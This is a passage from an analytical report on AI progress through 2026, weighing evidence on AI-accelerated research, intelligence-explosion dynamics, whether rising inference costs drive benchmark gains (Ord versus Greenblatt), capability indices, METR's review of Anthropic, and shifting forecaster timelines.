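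Cunningham and colleagues collect other measurements that show the same gap between activity and results. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey for the system card of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down.

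Tests of research ability also give mixed results. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of next steps in research projects with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. That suggests Claude is getting better at research judgement as well as coding, though Anthropic was again assessing its own model.

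### Whether the gains are large enough to sustain themselves

A moderate speed-up could fade as discoveries get harder to make, or it could lead to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues try to distinguish these cases. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep AI progress speeding up, with no growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

Their basic model is a circle with three links. A more capable model makes research more productive. More productive research finds more efficient training algorithms, which produce a more capable model for the same compute. The acceleration sustains itself if

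(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises that score by about 0.065 points, so the last term is about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

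Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at around 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. The estimate assumes that staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

At 9%, a one-point improvement leads to a little under 0.6 of a point more after one trip around the circle, then about a third of a point, and so on. The total gain levels off at more than twice the original improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a "reproduction number", the term epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one and fade if it is below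 one. The paper also argues that AI could cross the threshold before anyone noticed progress accelerating, and that rapid progress can happen without crossing it.

The 9% estimate could be too high or too low. Using the METR survey's figures for the same 16 points would lower it to between 2% and 4%. But if the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 17%, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year across the whole development process. Using that in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed.

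They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. That is reasonable, though the numbers are too rough to rule out the alternative. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI researchers as divided over whether and when AI will improve itself in this way. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%.

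If the threshold is crossed, the acceleration might still be short. AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The total cost falls by only about half, and further progress then depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such short accelerations "growth spurts".

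A shortage of compute could also end a spurt. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress had mostly helped large training runs. If new discoveries follow the same pattern, AI researchers could keep producing better algorithms that companies lack the chips to use fully. That would bring back the limits on money and chips that Ord's case for a slowdown relies on. But more capable models could also loosen those limits, since they earn more revenue, which pays for more chips.

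### How fast an intelligence explosion could go

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord looks at the most extreme possibility. Economists often model AI that improves itself with the equation

Ȧ = kA^r

where A is the AI's capability, Ȧ is the rate at which it increases, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is even slightly greater than 1, the equation has capability reaching infinity on a particular date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but such a model could describe a period of extremely fast progress before some limit takes over.

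Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to help build its successor before the successor can help build anything. He calls the time this takes the "generation time". If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Capability then can't reach infinity by any date, however large each finite improvement is. It could reach infinity only if the generation times shrank fast enough for their total, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, to stay finite.

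He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and all the doublings together take no more than four years. If each doubling still took two years because a new chip factory needed that long to build, computers would keep getting faster, but their speed would never become infinite.

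Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving pre-training takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off. AlphaGo Zero's progress also levelled off, even though each round took less than an hour.

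Ord also argues that comparing the feedback's strength at one moment with the 15% threshold can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because weak feedback can later become strong, or the reverse. He would still count a strong measurement as some evidence for an explosion, along with any trend in the feedback and any sign of how short the generation time could get. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times for pre-training and RL training.

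Timelines could shorten a great deal without an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and it then stayed at that speed, a year would bring as much progress as human researchers alone would have made in a decade. Ord considers even that dangerous. The evidence from Anthropic and METR still falls well short of showing a tenfold speed-up, and most of it comes from people estimating their own productivity.

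## The case that bills rise because the tasks are longer

In February 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed out two possible causes of the rise in compute per task since 2024. Models may be doing larger tasks, which a person would also take longer to do and charge more for. Or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

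Greenblatt calls only the second of these inference scaling. For a single task, his definition matches the usual one, because the human cost is fixed and any extra compute raises the share. It also lets us compare tasks of different lengths.

The distinction matters because an agent's cost can rise only so far as a share of the cost of human work. An agent that costs 1% as much as a person can become a hundred times more expensive before hiring the person is cheaper, and a developer can make that increase only once. Longer tasks don't bring the agent closer to that limit, because the price of human work rises with them.

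Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task that an agent can do for $10. A later agent can handle an eight-hour task, for which the person would charge $800.

| Invented case | Human cost | Agent cost | Agent cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour task | $100 | $10 | 10% |
| Eight-hour task, agent's cost grows with length | $800 | $80 | 10% |
| Eight-hour task, agent's cost grows faster | $800 | $400 | 50% |

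In the second row the bill is eight times as high as in the first, but the customer's savings also grow eightfold, from $90 to $720, so the agent is as good a bargain as before. In the third row the bill is forty times as high as in the first, with a factor of eight due to the longer task and a factor of five due to inference scaling.

If the same thing happens again, the agent moves up to a 64-hour task, which costs $6,400 in human labour. If the agent still cost 10% of that, its bill would be $640. If its bill grew another fortyfold, it would be $16,000, and few customers would want the agent.

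### Greenblatt's curve of budget against task length

Greenblatt's main plot shows an AI's time horizon at each budget, assuming someone uses the AI as well as possible for that money. Both axes are logarithmic. The line for humans is straight by definition, because a task twice as long takes twice as many paid hours.

He expects an AI's curve to start out roughly parallel to the human line, with cost growing roughly in proportion to task length. At some point the curve bends, and each further increase in task length costs much more. A better model shifts the whole curve slightly towards lower costs and can do longer tasks before the bend.

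The bend could be gradual in work that is easy to check, such as making software run faster. In Greenblatt's example, doubling the time horizon takes eight times as much inference. At that rate, the agent's cost relative to a person's quadruples each time the task length doubles. An agent that started at 5% of the human cost would reach 20% after one doubling and 80% after two.

In a second plot, Greenblatt replaces the budget with the agent's cost as a share of the human cost. A model that does longer tasks than its predecessor for the same share appears directly above it, and he doesn't count that gain as inference scaling. He would count it if the new model outperformed the old one only when its cost was a large share of the human cost.

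Greenblatt made up the data in these plots to illustrate what he expected. He suspected that most progress during 2025 came from models doing longer tasks at a similar share of human cost, but he didn't measure this. He thought some of the advances behind that year's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad were an exception, and probably came from making good use of much more inference relative to human cost.

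### What Ord found in METR's cost data

Two months earlier, Ord had tried to answer a similar question with real data in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He noted that over seven years the number of weights in leading models had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency had also improved enormously, so those figures alone couldn't show how costs had changed.

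Ord wanted to know the "hourly" cost of an agent, meaning the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon divided by the hours a person would need to do it. An agent that spends $26 on a task that would take a person two hours costs $13 an hour, even if the agent finishes in ten minutes.

Ord first asked METR how much its tests cost to run, but the totals wouldn't have helped because METR wants to find each model's best performance and sometimes keeps spending long after the score has stopped rising. He instead used the chart of time horizon against spending that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart also includes a line for human engineers.

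He read two points off each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the agent's hourly cost is lowest. The "saturation point" is where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. He admits that the second definition is somewhat arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer to the conditions behind METR's headline figures.

| Agent | Point on its curve | Hourly cost | Share of the human cost of $120 |
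|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 292% |

Both of Greenblatt's causes appear in the GPT-5 figures. A 45-minute task cost about $10 and a two-hour task $240, roughly 25 times as much. Task length accounts for a factor of 2.7, and inference scaling for the remaining factor of nine.

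But those two rows describe one model, and Greenblatt also expects a single model's costs to climb steeply once it nears its limit. He disagrees with Ord about how costs change from one model to the next. Ord found that agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points, though he calls the correlation at the sweet spots weak but clear. He concluded that "unsustainably increasing inference compute" caused part of METR's trend, and that everyday use of agents would fall further and further behind that trend.

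Ord calls this "moderate evidence", which may overstate its strength. The chart covers only a handful of agents, and he didn't calculate trend lines or plot hourly cost against release date. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's, so their true costs could be several times lower. Ord also warns against relying on the finding that some models cost as much as people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about a year before Grok 4, but their lowest hourly costs were the same. Epoch AI notes that every model in the analysis was among the best when it came out, so the comparison leaves out later price cuts.

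A second METR chart, from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, shows tokens used instead of dollars spent. Ord found a similar correlation there, with a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. But METR cautions that differences in software make it misleading to compare the models' token counts.

### Failed attempts and checking also cost money

At its time horizon, an agent fails half the time. If failed tasks can be retried and checking the results is free, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success, which at 50% is twice the cost of an attempt. The $80 agent in the earlier example then costs $160 per finished task, and the $400 agent costs $800, the same as a person would charge. Retrying may not help, though, since an agent that gets a task wrong once may get it wrong every time.

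A person also has to check the agent's work. METR thinks reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. For the eight-hour task, 10% is $80 of human labour, as much as the cheaper agent's bill. METR has also found that agents usually do better on software benchmarks than in messier real-world work, so benchmarks probably understate what agents cost in practice.

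*Agent economics*, a forum post that draws on Ord's earlier work on agent reliability, shows how failures could make long tasks unaffordable even if the price per hour never rises. Suppose the agent's chance of success halves with every two hours of work, and each attempt costs 10% of what a human would charge.

| Length of task | Chance of success | Cost per success as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
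| 2 hours | 50% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 160% |

The agent becomes more expensive than a person on tasks longer than about six and a half hours. Halving its price raises that threshold by only two hours, while making it reliable for twice as long doubles the threshold to about 13 hours. In this model, cheaper inference matters much less than a more reliable agent. But the calculation assumes that the agent starts over after every failure. An agent that notices a mistake halfway through and fixes it can avoid much of the cost of starting over.

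### The exchange between Ord and Greenblatt

Ord replied in the comments on a forum copy of the Redwood Research post. He thought Greenblatt's distinction between harmless and problematic inference scaling was promising, but wasn't sure Greenblatt had put the boundary in the right place.

Some of the data supported Greenblatt more strongly than his invented plots did. Ord estimated by eye that, in the early part of METR's curves, some agents' time horizons grew as the fifth power of compute or faster. At that rate, doubling the compute would make the longest feasible task at least 32 times longer, whereas Greenblatt had assumed its length would only double.

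Ord also raised two difficulties. First, he had expected a model with more RL training, such as o3, to beat its predecessor at every budget. But the OpenAI curves crossed, except for that of o1-preview, which was worse throughout, so an older model was sometimes cheaper. Second, even when a new model was better at every budget, the cost of reaching its limit could still rise, both in total and per hour.

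An invented case shows how that can happen. An old agent reaches its limit on two-hour tasks, which cost $20, or $10 an hour. A new one does the same tasks for $16 and reaches its own limit on ten-hour tasks, which cost $300, or $30 an hour. The new agent is better at everything, yet its most impressive results cost three times as much per hour. Ord said he didn't know what to make of this pattern. One reading is that headline time horizons are getting more expensive per hour while ordinary use gets cheaper, in which case both men would be partly right. (Ord said the same of sweet spots, but there the hourly cost can't rise if the new agent wins at every budget, because it could always do the old agent's cheapest task for no more money.)

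Greenblatt answered that METR's curves don't show the best an agent can do with each budget. METR gives the agent one large budget and then works out how it would have scored if someone had stopped it earlier. An agent with $100 to spend might use the first $50 reading the code and trying out ideas, and would score nothing if it had to stop there. If it had known from the start that it had only $50, it might have finished a simpler solution. Greenblatt said that GPT-5, for example, often completes important parts of a task only when its budget has nearly run out.

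Ord agreed that this was a good point. It weakens his sweet-spot figures in particular, because early cut-offs make agents look worse at low budgets than they are. The cut-offs could also explain some of the very steep growth he noticed at the start of the curves. It doesn't follow, though, that hourly costs were flat. METR (2026) makes the same distinction in a July note on measuring ability, which recommends telling both people and agents their budget in advance. METR says nobody yet knows how much difference this makes in practice.

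### What data would decide the question

A commenter on the Redwood Research post proposed checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the time horizon. If it does, agents are getting more expensive relative to people. The next table assumes a time horizon that doubles every four months, the faster of two trends METR has used, and an agent that starts at 10% of the human cost.

| Time for the cost of a task at the horizon to double | Growth in cost over a year | Growth in horizon over a year | Share of human cost after a year |
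|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 8 times | 5% |
| 4 months | 8 times | 8 times | 10% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 8 times | 20% |
| 2 months | 64 times | 8 times | 80% |

The doubling times in the middle rows differ by only a month, but that difference determines whether agents keep their price advantage or lose half of it each year. Ord has too few curves to estimate doubling times that precisely.

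Even a precise result could mislead, because cost at the limit can rise while every task gets cheaper, as the invented pair of agents shows. A better study would also fix the agent's cost at, say, 10% of the human cost and track the longest task it could complete within that budget. If that length grew as fast as the headline time horizon, Greenblatt would be right about where the progress came from. If the headline horizon grew faster, more of the progress would come from spending a rising share of the human cost, as Ord fears.

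Either test needs separate runs at several budgets, with the full cost of each run recorded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and analysis code behind its original time-horizon estimates, so outsiders can check how they were calculated. But reanalysing runs that had a single large budget can't show how an agent would have behaved with a smaller one.

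### Figures from 2026

The closest thing to such a test so far is METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), which covers a single task. It compares agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

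METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and estimated that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then ran agents on a version of the training program that people had already heavily optimised. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the final programs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports real improvements of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000, so the older models didn't fail for lack of money. This fits Greenblatt's view that spending more on old models couldn't have produced most of the gains that new ones bring.

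But the newer agents' progress also slowed as they spent more. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once they have found those, running the agents again adds little. That would explain why an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget can't beat a person with $10,000 just by running ten times. The largest expenditure horizon was also tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that had gone into the contest.

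Cheaper inference wouldn't have changed the result much, because experiments on rented chips made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The agents probably used those chips wastefully, but METR thinks a more efficient setup would cut costs a lot without dramatically changing the expenditure horizons. The human estimate is very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out people working with agents, though most companies use agents that way.

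McFadyen and colleagues provide broader but less direct evidence. Across their benchmarks, newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets because they solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. If those tasks would also take people longer, the extra tokens could still cost little compared with human work, as Greenblatt expects. Otherwise, the results look more like the pattern he said would count as inference scaling. The study didn't compare token use with the cost of human work, so it fits either explanation.

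The NanoGPT results may already be out of date. The Decoder notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. At the same price per step, that would cut its cost relative to a person by about a quarter.

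## Has capability growth slowed since the turn to inference?

On most broad measures, the best AI models have improved faster since late 2024 than before. They should have improved more slowly if AI companies had turned to inference because progress in general was nearing its limit. The clearest exception to the speedup comes from research work inside OpenAI, which is messier than benchmark tasks. Most of the measures ignore the cost of running the model, so they can't show whether each improvement is getting more expensive.

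### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI's index avoids this problem by combining more than fifty benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is using models tested on several of them, then gives every model one score. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

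The top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, which makes the size of the acceleration uncertain too. The faster pace has continued, though. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier, or about 16 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. That rise of seven points in two months is far above the trend, but one model is not enough to show that growth has sped up again.

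If the acceleration began exactly in April 2024, reasoning models can't have started it, because OpenAI didn't announce o1 until five months later. But the date is probably inexact, since Epoch AI had only a few record-setting models a year to estimate it from. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from April 2026, looks at the connection more directly. It fits several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checks how well each curve predicts results that weren't used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. For those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

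If learning to reason had given models only a one-time gain, the trend line for reasoning models would have been higher but no steeper. The steeper line still fits Ord's account, in which RL training temporarily produces gains with little compute.

The index doesn't account for cost. If one model uses $500 of compute per question and another uses 50 cents, they get the same score for the same answers.

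### Time horizons

Epoch AI estimates that METR's time horizons have also grown about 40% faster since October 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The apparent growth rate depends heavily on where the trend line starts.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, METR's original estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
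| From 2023 | 129 days | 7 times |
| From 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered some of them by 20%, which is about a third of one doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table, so it doesn't change the overall trend much.

A bigger problem is that METR is running out of long tasks. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May, had already reached that level. By August, METR had added no later model to its tracker. Time horizons therefore can't show whether growth sped up, slowed or stayed the same in the second half of 2026.

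The headline figure is also a poor guide to reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months later, reached roughly 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, although METR measured it on the newer set of tasks. METR considers the long-run trends at the two success rates very similar. A few months of flat results at 80% may therefore be weak evidence of a slowdown.

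METR limits the tokens and time an agent can use, but it checks that the token budget was large enough and doesn't adjust the result for how much compute the agent used. A model's time horizon can therefore rise because the model improved, because it used more compute, or both.

### Tests that ran out of questions

Scores on some benchmarks have risen from near zero to near the maximum. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best Tier 4 score had risen from about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 to 97.6%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but fixing errors can't account for most of a rise that large.

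ARC-AGI-1 is more useful here because ARC Prize also publishes what each model costs to run. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and Globaia now lists a best score of 98.5%. The o3 run that reached 87.5% in December 2024 cost $4,560 a puzzle, while ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents a puzzle. On this test, at least, the later gains didn't come from ever-higher spending. But developers had a long time to train on puzzles of this kind, so the pattern may not hold for new kinds of work.

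Once a benchmark score reaches 98%, it stops rising even if models keep improving. Scores can also mislead before that point. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 31% to 83%, but OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The audit also found that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions.

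### What METR found inside Anthropic

Public benchmarks leave out the models that companies haven't released. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It fitted a trend to the scores of released and unreleased Anthropic models on the company's own version of the Epoch index, and found that they had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since.

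That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

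METR cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from companies other than Anthropic. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has been catching up, but it may be too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

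The jump could also be temporary. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained that model with an unusually large amount of compute for the company. If so, later models could fall back to a slower pace. METR's report offers some evidence against this. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it.

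Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing it risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also had access to data on what agents spent on benchmark tasks and on Anthropic's inference spending over time. Those data could show whether the gains were getting more expensive, which the 1.9 figure can't show because it is a trend in scores alone.

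### Flat results on OpenAI's own research tasks

The best evidence of a stall comes from the writer Ramez Naam. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he looked at how OpenAI's models did on real research tasks at the company. On his reading, the length of task they could complete 80% of the time stayed roughly flat from January to July 2026. If it had doubled every four months, it would have nearly tripled.

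Real tasks are a better guide to useful work than benchmarks, so this result deserves some weight. It also fits Ord's view that recent gains are concentrated in work that a computer can check. But it covers one company for six months, uses the stricter success rate, and ends before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved. Two tasks that each take a person four hours can differ greatly in how clear the instructions are, and a measure based on length would miss that.

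Naam and METR could both be right, because METR found faster progress by Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, while Naam found little progress by OpenAI's models on messier ones. Repeating Naam's comparison using Astra would help show whether his result reflects a real weakness on messy tasks or a pause between models.

### Which predictions the record counts against

Ord expected noticeable slowing mainly from 2027 and thought that scores that ignore cost might keep rising anyway, so fast progress in 2026 can't refute his forecast.

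METR's findings suggest that Ord could be right about compute but wrong about the overall pace of progress. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up without any acceleration in training compute, so something else, probably AI's help with research, may be able to make up for the weaker contribution from compute that Ord predicts. METR also saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, which covers most of 2027. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the investigation.

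The record is much harder to reconcile with a ceiling by 2026. The index rose from about 142 for o1 to 174. Someone who took the disappointing pre-training runs of late 2024 to mean that the best models were about to stop improving would have expected it to flatten. The index ignores the cost of inference, but that doesn't weaken this evidence, because a ceiling means that models can't get much better even if companies spend more.

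The results provide less evidence about LeCun's and Marcus's objections. A language model could keep improving on mathematics and programming for years and still lack the understanding of the physical world that LeCun thinks it needs.

### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the new model predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point.

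By April 2026 the group had reversed direction and was forecasting earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They use the term for a system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. They cited METR's new data, a faster estimate of how quickly time horizons double, and Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6. In August they moved their dates slightly earlier again.

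The largest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The six also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

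They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates, with late 2027 from extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is done by AI, and mid-2028 from extending staff estimates of their own productivity.

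This is a big change to base mainly on one investigation of one company, and the group calls its attempt to explain the model's error highly preliminary. A one-time jump would fit METR's data just as well as a continuing acceleration would. If the pace stays where it is, progress in 2027 will equal about two years of progress at the old rate. In the group's model, where each improvement speeds up the next, it will equal four to five years. Globaia cites an alternative by three writers at the publication Scheme, in which one large training run caused the jump and the real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times. In that case, the writers estimate that superintelligence would arrive around 2030.

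Some other commentators reacted less strongly to the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Larger groups of forecasters gave much later dates before METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, on a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, more than a year later than the site's mid-2031 forecast for "Strong AGI" shortly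 after o3 appeared. A year and a half of rapid benchmark gains hadn't made its forecast earlier.

The AI Futures Project hardly mentions inference scaling among its reasons for these changes. When Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he did say that "events like the pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, comes closer to Ord's argument. It predicts that the growth of time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL training takes up a sizable share of compute spending, but still gives a median of three years to AGI.

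One explanation of why outsiders underestimated the pace does involve inference. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers do, so they can get much more out of the same models.

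## Does more training still improve a model that thinks for a fixed length?

RL training seems to improve models even when they don't reason for longer, but outsiders can't tell how large that improvement is at the frontier. The best-known estimate comes from two charts with no numbers on their compute axes. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index don't show whether models have become better at reasoning or just reason for longer. The difference matters because longer reasoning increases the cost of every question.

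### Splitting one model's gains in two

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord assumes Anthropic used the older model as the starting point for the newer one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can think for different lengths of time, so Ord could plot its score against the number of tokens it wrote. With tokens on a logarithmic axis, the points fell roughly along a straight line. He used that line to estimate what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score with the number of tokens the older model used. The difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the part of the gain that came from training without any extra thinking. He attributed the rest to longer thinking.

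| Test | Gain at the older model's length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, high-school competition problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, practice papers for the AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains of thought used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers, and on GPQA Diamond they used more than ten times as many.

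The 92% is probably a little high, because scores can't fall below zero, so the line can't stay straight at the bottom. Ord says the training part stays much smaller with any reasonable curve he fits. If Anthropic also improved the underlying model in other ways between the two releases, RL accounts for even less of the improvement than the table shows.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* had earlier attributed the gain between the same two models about equally to training and to longer thinking. It treated the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off as the effect of training. But even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and Ord counted the benefit of those tokens as an effect of longer thinking. The two analyses also use different units, since Epoch AI converts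 scores into the amount of pre-training compute that would have produced them.

A split like this depends on which of the two changes comes first. The scores in the next table are invented to match the total gain on MATH level 5.

| Invented scores | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL training | 50% | 52% |
| After RL training | 56% | 84% |

Ord's method trains the model first and lengthens its answers afterwards, so training adds 6 points and length adds 28. If the answers are lengthened first, length adds 2 points and training adds 32. Most of the gain therefore requires both training and longer answers. Real models without RL training make poor use of extra length, so the top right-hand figure, for long answers without training, is probably roughly right.

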